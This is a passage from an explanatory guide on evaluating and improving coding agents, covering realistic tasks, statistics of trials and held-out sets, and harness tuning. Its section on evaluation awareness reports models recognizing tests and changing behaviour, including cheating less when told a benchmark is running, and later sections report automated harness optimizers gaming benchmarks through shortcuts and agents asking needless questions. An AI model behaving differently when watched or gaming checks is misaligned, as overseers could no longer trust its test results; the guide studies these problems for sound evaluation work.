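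Slinko and colleagues ran four models three times on each version. Splitting the issues roughly doubled the cost per task, and the questions raised it moderately. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by about as much as they varied between repeated runs. The study reports no significance tests, so a small effect remains possible.

This experiment gives a team choosing a model by success rate no reason to prefer the split tasks. But a team that estimated its costs from the original tasks could be off by a factor of two.

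The experiment's design may explain why success barely changed. The agent still receives every requirement in the original issue, spread over several messages. These messages are fixed in advance, so the user never objects to a bad edit or changes a requirement after seeing the result. The experiment tests whether the timing of information matters, but real users often leave some information out entirely.

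It also doesn't show whether a benchmark with a higher alignment score better predicts real performance. The JetBrains data covers only what users wrote, not whether the agent succeeded. To test the score, someone would need to run the same agents on several benchmarks with different scores and compare the results with how those agents performed for real users.

Longer conversations aren't always more realistic. In customer service, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found that simulated conversations were substantially longer than production ones, in both words and turns. A test suite that matches the frequencies of real use will contain almost no rare requests. Slinko and colleagues recommend separate tests for rare requests that could do serious harm, such as destructive commands.

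### Wording and missing information

*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2026) rewrites benchmark issues as users would phrase them, following patterns in real exchanges between developers and agents. Each rewritten task is still a single message. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of rewriting changes several things at once, so a drop in success could come from the casual style or from the facts left out.

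Kim and colleagues separate the two. They first compared 718 opening requests from SWE-chat with the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Users stated only the problem, sometimes with minor extra details, in 88% of the real requests, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. They then made several versions of 381 benchmark tasks, all with the same code and tests.

With requests that matched the real ones, the success rates of seven models fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points, or 6.4 on average. Tests on four of the models show where the losses came from:

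| Change to the request | Average change in success |
|---|---|
| Bug fix: casual style, same facts | 0.0 points |
| Bug fix: also remove reproduction steps, environment and extra details | −1.8 points |
| Bug fix: also remove the desired behaviour | −8.0 points |
| Feature: casual style, same facts | −1.8 points |
| Feature: remove the reason for wanting it | −3.4 points |

Neither style change had a statistically significant effect. A team with limited time should therefore prioritize matching which facts users leave out over copying their slang.

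A request such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" does not specify the desired behaviour. The server could return an empty list or an error message, and the hidden tests may accept only one. An agent that chooses the other fails even if its code works. Part of the 8-point loss may therefore reflect wrong guesses about what the user wanted, not weaker programming.

Real users might also have supplied the missing fact later. The agents in this study couldn't ask for it, and the requests came only from the first message of each session, which can leave out a lot, as SessionFarmer's results show. The 6.4-point drop is therefore a good estimate of the effect of a sparse request on its own, but it may overstate how often agents fail over a whole session.

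Realistic requests also changed the ranking, although the evidence for this is weaker. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second place, going from 0.6 points behind DeepSeek V4 Flash to 2.4 ahead, and from 1.0 behind Qwen3.7 Plus to 0.5 ahead. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points relative to Qwen, but the average scores they publish imply only 1.5. Price is a stronger practical reason to choose MiMo, which cost 6.5 cents per realistic task, while Qwen cost 16.1. None of the seven models was among the strongest available, and better models may infer more of what users omit.

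The length of real requests also varies by source. The SWE-chat requests in this study averaged 1,427 characters, or around 250 words, whereas the first messages in the JetBrains sessions averaged 31 words. Pasted code and error messages may explain some of the difference. A team that isn't allowed to use individual messages can still imitate their general style. For *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), developers used only aggregate statistics to write short, colloquial requests that often omit the target file or how to handle unusual cases.

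### The code behind the request

Two requests can look alike and require very different work. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks by examining the reference solution to each task. They measured three properties:

- *Spread* describes how a change is distributed over the project's files and folders.
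- *Novelty* is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and removed lines. Replacing one timeout value removes a line and adds a line, so its novelty is 0.5.
- *Centrality* combines how much the changed code depends on other code and other code depends on it, how often developers have recently edited it, and how complex it is.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures, even when both are described as testing the same kind of work. For example, FeatureBench and FeatBench both cover new features but differ in novelty. FeatureBench deletes existing code and asks the agent to restore it, so most solutions have a novelty near 1. Novelty is much lower in FeatBench, which includes only changes to existing functions.

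These differences could affect what a score means for a particular team. Across 14,922 runs by six agents, successes were more concentrated among tasks with low spread and low centrality. A team that mostly edits shared, heavily connected code might see fewer successes than a benchmark full of isolated changes would suggest. This is only an association, and one benchmark supplied 56% of the tasks, so differences between the benchmarks may explain some of it.

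Shayanfar and colleagues propose that teams calculate the same measures for their own completed changes and look for kinds of work that a benchmark lacks. They haven't yet tried this with a company. They also advise teams to record which past changes can't become tasks because the request or tests are missing.

This comparison works best alongside a count of request types. When the agent only explains code, there is no change to measure, and counting messages labelled "bug fix" doesn't show whether a fix changed one line or twenty files.

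### Whether the agent can tell it is a test

A task could match real use in all these ways and still contain a clue that it is a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the result may not reflect how it behaves in real use.

To measure how well a model can tell tests from real use, researchers show it transcripts of both and ask which is which. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Needham and colleagues (2025) found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts and found values from 0.76 to 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest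 model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

Comparing tests run on one model with real sessions from another can distort these numbers, because the result may reflect differences in writing style. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real sessions, every judge, including the GPT and Gemini models, rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Li and colleagues recommend taking real sessions from the same model family as the model being tested.

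A model that recognizes a test when asked also may not notice one unprompted, or act on it if it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model represents internally from what it expresses or does. Evidence on behaviour is less consistent than on recognition. Abdelnabi and Salem reported in 2025 that altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of that effect varied between models.

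*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares safety evaluations, in which an agent meets a warning or restriction during a long task, with similar decisions in production. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in production, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions changed success in opposite directions. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

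A small experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests the opposite. In a task designed to tempt agents into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the first sentence of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding about objectives.

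In one of these two studies, tests made agents look worse than they were, and in the other a clue about the test made an agent look better, so a simple correction won't work. Developers' own reports don't yet settle the matter. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

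The UK's AI Security Institute uses its staff's real coding sessions to separate clues in the environment from clues in the task itself. A team can remove some clues in the environment easily, for example by renaming a suspicious folder. Clues in the task can be harder to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) acknowledges that a model may have good reason to doubt that any task with very high stakes is real, because people probably don't yet give models such work.

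### Tests built from production conversations

OpenAI avoids many of these clues by starting from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers randomly sample recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow this use of their data. They cut each conversation after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. Model judges then measure how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. These rates are the forecast, which the researchers check after release by running the same judges on real traffic.

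They also checked whether GPT-5.2 could recognize these simulations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations. It often based these judgements on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the conversations. In practice, an older model will have written them, and Li and colleagues found that replacing even the last nine messages didn't remove the original model's recognizable style.

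The forecasts were useful mainly when behaviour changed. For misbehaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in the categories that could be compared. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the method did.

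Williams and colleagues found that differences between the test software and the production system caused most of the simulation's largest errors. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Using conversations from the previous model contributed much less error.

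Agents make this harder because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. For internal coding sessions, the researchers had a second model simulate the tools' results. They gave it the original trace, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it picked the simulation 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

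Teams without production data can forecast from public conversations instead, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the forecasts still correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would misbehave less. That result concerns chat, and nobody has shown that it holds for agents with tools.

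The method also tests only one reply at a time, so it can miss problems that build up as a user reacts to the model. Even a random sample of a million simulated conversations will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

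## Running focused experiments in order

A team with tasks it trusts can start using them to improve its agent. The safest way is to run one small experiment at a time:

1. Run the current agent on all the tasks to get a baseline.
2. Pick one failure from the traces.
3. Write down one hypothesis about its cause.
4. Make one change that should fix the failure if the hypothesis is right.
5. Run the tasks for that behaviour several times with the old and new versions.
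6. Run the regression tasks.
7. Run the *held-out set*, a group of tasks that nobody uses during development.
8. Release the new version to a small share of users.
9. Collect new traces and choose the next failure.

Small checks come first because many changes don't fix even the problem they target, and a few dozen trials are often enough to show this. LangChain labels its tests by behaviour, so a developer working on file handling can run only the file-handling tests. The held-out set comes late because it becomes less reliable each time a team uses it.

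One failing test is enough to start a focused experiment. In an example from fitting LangChain's harness to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, NVIDIA describes a test in which the model had to return the last line of a file too long to read in one call. The model made one call and answered "x" instead of "opal-fox-91". A developer might suppose that the model failed to recognize that it had only part of the file, and could test this by making the tool's message clearer.

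It helps to decide in advance what would count as success. In *Is the cheap model good enough?*, Bennett (2026) considered replacing Claude Opus 5.5 in his programming agent with the cheaper Qwen3.8 Flash. Before running anything, he required lower cost per solved problem, at least the same accuracy and no noticeable loss of speed, with a target of 15 seconds per problem. He planned to run Qwen in a loop where one call plans the work and another carries it out. Because this would change both the model and the way it is called, he also tested Qwen with a single call to separate the two effects.

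Each comparison needs a fresh run of the old version as well as the new one. Anthropic's engineers have noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, though they haven't measured the effect. Running both versions on the same machines over the same hours keeps these differences from skewing the comparison.

### Three rounds with one agent

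Suppose the team behind the coding agent from the earlier examples has 20 tasks for each of three behaviours: running the project's tests before reporting success, asking about unclear requests, and acting on clear requests without a needless question. It also has 40 regression tasks, and it runs every task five times per version. The scores are invented:

| Version | Runs the tests | Asks when unclear | Acts when clear | Regression tasks | Decision |
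|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 30% | 95% | 98% | |
| Round 1: reminder to run the tests | 88% | 31% | 94% | 98% | Release |
| Round 2: ask if a request is ambiguous | 87% | 86% | 61% | 97% | Reject |
| Round 3: look for the answer, then ask | 88% | 83% | 92% | 98% | Release |

In the first round, the team looks at sessions where the agent reported success without running the tests. In the traces, the agent rereads its own code and then stops. The team hypothesizes that nothing in the harness prompts the agent to test, and adds a reminder that appears when the agent tries to finish. The pass rate rises from 45% to 88%, and from 44% to 81% on 15 held-out tasks for the same behaviour. A tenth of the company's programmers use the new version for a week, and then everyone gets it.

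Next, the team suspects that the agent guesses because the prompt never mentions asking questions, so it adds the instruction "Ask if a request could mean more than one thing." The agent now asks about most unclear requests, but it also asks needless questions in more than a third of the trials with clear ones. The pass rate over all 500 trials rises from 82% to 86%, and a team that looked only at that total would have released this version. Because of the needless questions, the team rejects it without running it on the held-out set.

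The traces from the failed round suggest a better hypothesis. The agent was asking questions before it had read the project, often about things explained by notes in the code. In the third round, the team instead instructs the agent to look for the answer first, and to ask only if it can't find one and a wrong guess would matter. This keeps most of the gain and removes most of the harm. On the held-out tasks, the rate of asking when the task is unclear rises from 28% to 72%. As expected, this 44-point gain is smaller than the 52-point gain on the tasks the team had studied.

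Some harm may remain on clear requests, because with 100 trials per version, a fall from 94% to 92% is compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 5. In a new random sample of 100 sessions from the gradual release, the agent guessed in 6, compared with 17 in the original sample. The next failure to fix is a side effect of the first round that appears in the new traces. In one large project, the agent now runs a 20-minute set of tests after every small edit.

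### When to begin

Practitioners disagree about how early to start. Anthropic advises writing the first 20 to 50 tasks early, because evaluations get harder to build the longer a team waits. Early on, a team can readily turn product requirements into tests, but later it has to work out what success means from a system that is already running. Two engineers can also read the same specification differently, and writing a test forces them to settle the difference. Anthropic also recommends writing tests for planned abilities that the agent doesn't have yet.

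Mullen and Gunderman at Google think evaluations make no sense until a coding agent can handle routine work on its own code. Before then, they advise developers to follow their hunches and try things. They reserve evaluations for the second phase, when the main job is to make sure that a new prompt or model hasn't made the agent worse.

The disagreement is partly about what the tests are for. A team that uses tests to define the product needs them at the start, while a team that uses them to protect working behaviour has little use for them until something works. Early tests also take more work to maintain, because a test that checks for a particular tool breaks when the team renames or removes it.

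Anthropic's examples fit either view. The Claude Code team began by making fast changes based on feedback from employees and users, and added evaluations later. The team behind Bolt, an AI tool for building apps, started work on evaluations when its agent was already widely used, and built its evaluation system in three months. Nobody has compared similar teams that started at different times.

Google's rule also applies only to coding agents. An airline's booking agent will never work on its own code, and its first real users are customers. A reasonable compromise is to write a few tests of outcomes as soon as real failures appear and leave the larger suite until the design is stable. Any rule that would be disastrous to break should be tested before outsiders use the agent.

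### How many trials it takes

Chance can make a new version look better or worse than it is. Before an experiment, a team can calculate how many trials it needs. Two choices matter besides the size of the improvement. The *significance level* is the risk of finding a difference when there is none, usually 5%. The *power* is the chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, usually 80%. If the old version passes a share $p_1$ of trials and the new one $p_2$, the number of independent trials needed per version is roughly

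$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% takes about 36 trials per version. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250, mostly because the gap is a sixth as large and the formula squares it.

Anthropic claims that a small suite is enough at first. With 20 tasks run once each, a team can reliably detect a rise in success rate from 50% to about 88%, and with 50 tasks a rise to about 76%. Early changes often have effects that large, which supports the claim, but a mature agent seldom improves by so much at once.

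Bjarnason and colleagues used their runs on SWE-bench Verified to calculate how many full runs a comparison needs. At the typical variation they observed, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Scores still varied about as much when the model's *temperature* was set to zero, which should make it always choose the most likely next word. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second passed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour the team wants to measure.

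### Why repeats of one task are not independent

A single trial can be a very misleading measure of an agent. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first run of a task and 0.10 on its third. Repeating a task gives a better estimate for that task but little information about others. Running the timeout task 36 times would show the programmers how their agent handles that request, but not how it handles unclear requests in general.

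Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two kinds of variation with the *intraclass correlation*:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks, which arises because some are harder than others, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between repeated trials of the same task. A high ICC means that repeated trials of a task tend to give the same result, so each new trial adds little information. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level. With 20 tasks, eight trials each and an ICC of 0.6, the 160 trials give about as much information as 31 independent ones for estimating how the agent will do on new tasks.

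When a team can run only a fixed number of trials, more tasks therefore usually help more than more repeats. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, results vary much more between tasks than between repeats of the same task. With 400 trials, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Miller shows that if the tasks' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third, running it four times reduces the variance by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

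A common mistake is to calculate the margin of error as if every trial were independent. One of Mustahsan and colleagues' formulas does this, which contradicts their analysis of the two kinds of variance. Miller recommends averaging each task's trials, then calculating the margin of error from those averages. Related tasks need a similar correction. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one.

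Mustahsan and colleagues also argue that a team replacing one part of an agent should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. A team following this rule can reject a clear improvement. Suppose the old version always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the new one has a 95% chance of passing each task. Accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, but the ICC falls from 1 to 0 because the tasks no longer differ in difficulty. A team that cares about consistency can instead report pass^k, the chance that all k trials pass.

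### Comparing versions task by task

When both versions run on the same tasks, a team can compare them task by task. Differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. Suppose each version runs once on 100 tasks:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 57 | 3 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 28 |

The pass rate rose from 60% to 69%. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on the 9-point difference would be about 13 points either way, so the gain could easily be luck. But 85 of the tasks had the same result both times. Only 15 changed, and 12 of those changed for the better. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses just these 15:

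$$\chi^2=\frac{(|12-3|-1)^2}{12+3}=4.27.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the same two scores now provide reasonable evidence of an improvement.

The benefit depends on how strongly the two versions' results correlate. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting the rise from 70% to 75% takes about 625 tasks instead of 1,250. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns of a common mistake in this calculation. Some calculators return a sample size based on the variance of only one version, and applying the correction for correlation to that number leaves out the second version's variance. The result is half the required number of tasks. The paper's example requires about 1,028.

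Repeated trials still need grouping by task. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents' memory, ran each of 60 tasks three times with each agent. Its analysis treats the 180 pairs of runs as 60 groups. In one comparison, the first agent did better in 21 pairs and the second in 15. If the agents were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 52% of the time.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses $r$, the share of variation in single-run scores that reflects real differences between agents, to calculate how many runs each agent needs when several are being ranked. A common target is a reliability of 0.8, which takes $4(1-r)/r$ runs per agent. That is four runs if half of the variation reflects real differences and sixteen if only a fifth does.

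### Picking the best of many variants

Trying many variants also inflates the best score. Suppose a team writes 20 equally good prompts and runs each once on 50 tasks, with the agent having a 60% chance of passing each task. Luck alone gives each prompt's score a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations, or about 13 points, above the true value. The team would report a winner at about 73%, but a rerun of that prompt would probably score close to 60%.

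Running each task four times would halve this bias to about 6.5 points, while trying more variants would increase it. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) calls the bias *context overfitting* and uses the example of someone choosing among 64 prompts on a shared set of questions. With 64 prompts and the same 50 tasks, the best prompt would look about 16 points better than it is.

Rerunning the winning prompt on the same tasks removes the luck of particular runs, but it doesn't show whether the prompt suits those tasks better than others. The team also needs to test it on tasks that weren't used to choose it. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), models tried to improve agents' harnesses. In 115 of 162 attempts, the final score on new tasks was lower than the best score seen during the search. Picking the best score may explain the drop, but the paper notes that the new tasks may also have differed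 from those used in the search.

A small development set can hide real differences too. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking claims against evidence each got 16 of 24 development examples right. On 120 held-out examples, one got 10 more right than the other.

### Why held-out sets wear out

*Better Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain splits the tasks for each behaviour into a set for improving the agent and a held-out set, so both sets cover every behaviour. Variations on one seed case should stay in the same set, because a prompt tuned to one variation will probably pass the others.

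Even so, the held-out set becomes less reliable with reuse. If a team repeatedly revises a version based on its held-out results, it gradually selects for whatever does well on those particular tasks. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 attributes each and gave every record a random label, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. They then looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training half and the held-out half, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It was over 63% accurate on the held-out half but only 50% accurate on new data.

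Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns. If the scores on the training and held-out data are close, it reports only that they agree. If they differ, it gives a deliberately imprecise number. Dwork and colleagues proved that a held-out set can stay reliable through a very large number of such checks, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

A simpler version of the argument counts answers. After ten yes-or-no answers from the held-out set, a team following a fixed plan could have ended up with at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different versions. The chance that the set is misleading is therefore at most 1,024 times what it would be for a version chosen in advance. With $n$ independent tasks, the chance that the score is at least 10 points too high is at most

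$$1024\,e^{-2n(0.1)^2}.$$

Keeping this below 5% takes about 500 tasks. With 50 tasks, the formula guarantees nothing.

This is a worst case, and a team that makes sensible changes will usually do much better. Some easy precautions are still worthwhile. The team should use the held-out set only for versions it might release, and check only whether the gain held up. If someone reads a held-out trace to find out why the agent failed, the team should move that task to the development set and add a new one to the held-out set.

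*VERSE* (2026) gives more detail than that to the model that revises the harness. The model receives a summary of results on a validation set, including which tasks its last edit fixed or broke. *VERSE* then uses the same set to select the final harness. The paper warns that the validation score can therefore overstate accuracy on new tasks, so a team using this method needs a third set for the final check.

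### LangChain's harness experiments

LangChain has published an unusually detailed account of such improvements. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, reports a rise from 52.8% to 66.5% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed the same throughout. Models read the traces of each run and suggested causes of failure, and the developers made a targeted change for each:

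| Failure in the traces | Change to the harness |
|---|---|
| The agent reread its code and stopped without testing it | Instructions to plan, build, test and fix, plus a reminder before it finishes |
| It made mistakes while looking for files and programs | A list of folders and available tools at the start |
| It ran out of time | Warnings about the time left |
| It made small edits to the same file over and over | A suggestion to rethink after a set number of edits |

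The amount of reasoning also affected the score. The agent scored 53.9% with the model's highest reasoning setting throughout, because it kept running out of time, and 63.6% with the next setting down. The final version used the highest setting for planning and checking and the lower one for the work in between. That raised the score by another 2.9 points, which is fewer than three tasks and could be luck.

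The overall gain of 13.7 points is about 12 of the 89 tasks. If both scores came from single runs and weren't compared task by task, a gain of that size would fall just short of the 5% significance level. But the final score doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks, so it is probably an average over several runs, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Selection is a bigger concern, because the same 89 tasks supplied both the failures and the final score. Some of the changes also fit the benchmark better than they fit ordinary work. Trivedy acknowledges that real programming seldom has strict time limits, and the new prompt told the agent that automated tests would check its work. The experiments are good evidence that changes to a harness can matter a lot, but they don't show how much programmers would gain in ordinary work. The post gives separate scores only for the reasoning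 settings, so another team can't tell which changes to copy first.

*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, though the ranking barely changed. Faulty tasks can therefore shift a score by almost as much as LangChain's whole series of improvements, which is a good reason to check tasks before tuning an agent on them.

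### Letting a model revise the agent

In April 2026, LangChain automated more of the process with Better Harness, in which a model reads the traces, proposes one change and reruns the tests. If the change makes passing tests fail, the model tries to fix those failures without losing the gain. One change can include edits to both a prompt and a tool if neither edit works alone. People then review the result and remove instructions that only suit the development tasks.

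Trivedy ran the process with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 on a small sample of tests. Earlier agents had asked too many questions, and several of the new instructions dealt with that. One was "Do not ask for details the user already supplied." Another told the agent to use reasonable defaults when the request clearly implied them, so it no longer delayed tasks over trivial missing details. A team should also test an instruction like this on unclear requests, since an agent could take it as permission to guess.

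Mullen and Gunderman suggest a similar loop, in which a model edits its own prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests are used to check for regressions. Stopping at the first pass is risky when results vary between trials. If an agent has a 20% chance of passing a task and the model tries ten useless edits with one trial each, there is an 89% chance that at least one edit will appear to work. The loop should require several passes in a row, then confirm the result with new trials.

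In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how much of an automated gain is real. They used three automated systems to improve harnesses for 11 models on four benchmarks, and examined the 21 cases with a significant gain. They measured overfitting by disabling any shortcuts they found in the new harness and recording how far the score fell. They measured the effect of extra computation by giving the original harness as much computation as the new one used. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

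Some shortcuts were extreme. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, one system wrote a 503-line program of fixed rules that passed every development task without using the language model. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice test, one recurring option is that another option is right but a stronger result can be proved. This was the correct answer to 21 of the 35 development questions, and all three systems learned to choose it.

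Held-out tasks didn't reliably expose these shortcuts because they came from the same benchmark. One small model got 60% of the held-out LiveMath questions right, including all 53 that contained the recurring option but only 22 of the other 71.

Choosing the final harness by its score on a separate validation set helped in 10 of 16 cases and hurt in 6. On SWE-bench Verified coding tasks, it raised the average held-out score by 8.5 points. Ding and colleagues also found less overfitting on that benchmark, but their method detects only shortcuts that someone can identify. In two coding cases, the method attributed none of the gain to overfitting or computation, yet the new harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

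A held-out set therefore works better when it differs from the development set in the same ways that real use will. The programmers could reserve whole projects, or use sessions recorded after they made the change. They should also record what each version costs to run, so that they don't attribute an improvement to a better method when it came from attempting each task five times.

### When to move, replace or delete a task

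Before a team moves a capability task to the regression suite, it needs good evidence that the agent passes it reliably. Five passes in a row are weak evidence, since an agent with a 55% chance of passing each run would do that about one time in twenty. By the same standard, twenty passes in a row rule out pass rates below about 86%.

Regression tasks can then block harmful changes automatically. Google Cloud's *Use your eval as a CI gate with Agents CLI* (2026) describes a tool that stops developers from merging a change if the average score falls below a limit they set. Mullen and Gunderman, by contrast, advise against blocking changes based on single runs and prefer to track pass rates across larger batches.

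The number of failures allowed matters more than whether there is a limit. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of passing each of 40 regression tasks. Requiring all 40 to pass would block 55% of harmless changes. Allowing up to three failures would block less than 1%, but could miss a change that completely breaks one task. Rerunning each failed task several times mostly solves this problem, because a broken task will keep failing. Trivedy also keeps a list of tests that should always pass and investigates any sudden failure among them.

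A suite is *saturated* when the agent passes every task that can be solved. It can still catch regressions, but it can't show improvement. Even before that point, progress looks slower than it is because only the hardest tasks remain. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code review company that was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because the company's single-attempt coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built new tests with agents. The programmers could similarly replace obvious gaps, such as the timeout request, with gaps that an agent discovers only halfway through the work.

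Some tasks should be removed from the suite. Terminal-Bench went from 74 tasks to 66 in version 4.0. Its maintainers removed two tasks because every current model they considered passed all five attempts, two because models refused to do them, two because solutions had become public, and two because of quality or compatibility problems. A product team would also delete a test when it no longer wants the tested behaviour, or when another test checks the same decision. Trivedy calls this "spring cleaning" and doesn't think a suite should only grow. Tests for rare but severe harm should stay even if the agent always passes them.

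Any such change can make old and new scores incomparable. If an agent passes all 10 easy tasks and 15 of 30 hard ones, it scores 62.5%. Removing the easy tasks lowers its score to 50%, though the agent is the same. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show how much users must redo after a change. If the first number changes, as it does after a new task or prompt, they must rerun the agents. If the second changes, they can keep the traces and just regrade them, and if the third changes, old results still stand.

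## Whether a larger evaluation suite makes an agent better

LangChain warns that blindly adding hundreds or thousands of tests can create an "illusion" of progress, because the agent may score well on a suite that doesn't reflect what matters in production. Its argument is that developers change the agent in response to failing tests. If a test of efficient file reading fails, for example, someone edits the system prompt or the file tool's description until it passes. Each test therefore has a lasting influence on the agent, and a test of something users don't need can make the agent worse at tasks that matter to them.

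The score can also rise when the agent hasn't changed. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tests and the team adds 300 easier ones, of which it passes 285, the score rises from 60% to 86%. Testing many versions on the same tasks and picking the best one inflates the score too.

LangChain bases its warning on experience and reports no controlled comparison. To test the claim, a team could score several changes to one agent on both a large general suite and a small targeted one. It would then release each change to a random group of users, even those that scored badly, and see which suite better predicted the results. No company seems to have published this experiment, so the evidence comes from incidents and from looser comparisons between test scores and real use.

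### How a suite can fail

More tests help with some problems and make others worse:

| Problem | Effect of adding tests | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No test covers the behaviour | Helps only if a new test covers it | Look for missing behaviours in traces and the specification |
| The behaviour's tests carry little weight in the total | Makes it worse if the new tests cover other things | Report each behaviour separately |
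| Tests repeat one another | Adds cost but little information | Delete near-copies and write more varied tests |
| False alarms teach people to ignore failures | Makes it worse | Rerun failed tests and repair unstable ones |
| Nobody acts on the results | None | Decide in advance which results block a release |

The airline's 200-task suite, whose total rose while clarifying questions collapsed, had the second problem.

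False alarms multiply quickly as a suite grows. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of passing each of 200 tests, and the results are independent. The chance that all 200 pass is

$$0.99^{200}\approx 0.13.$$

So 87% of runs contain at least one failure even if nobody has broken anything. With 20 such tests, only 18% would.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes break something, and that the suite always catches them. Runs will fail after all 10 harmful changes and after about 78 of the 90 harmless ones. Only about one failed run in nine then comes from a real fault, and after enough false alarms developers may stop investigating failures.

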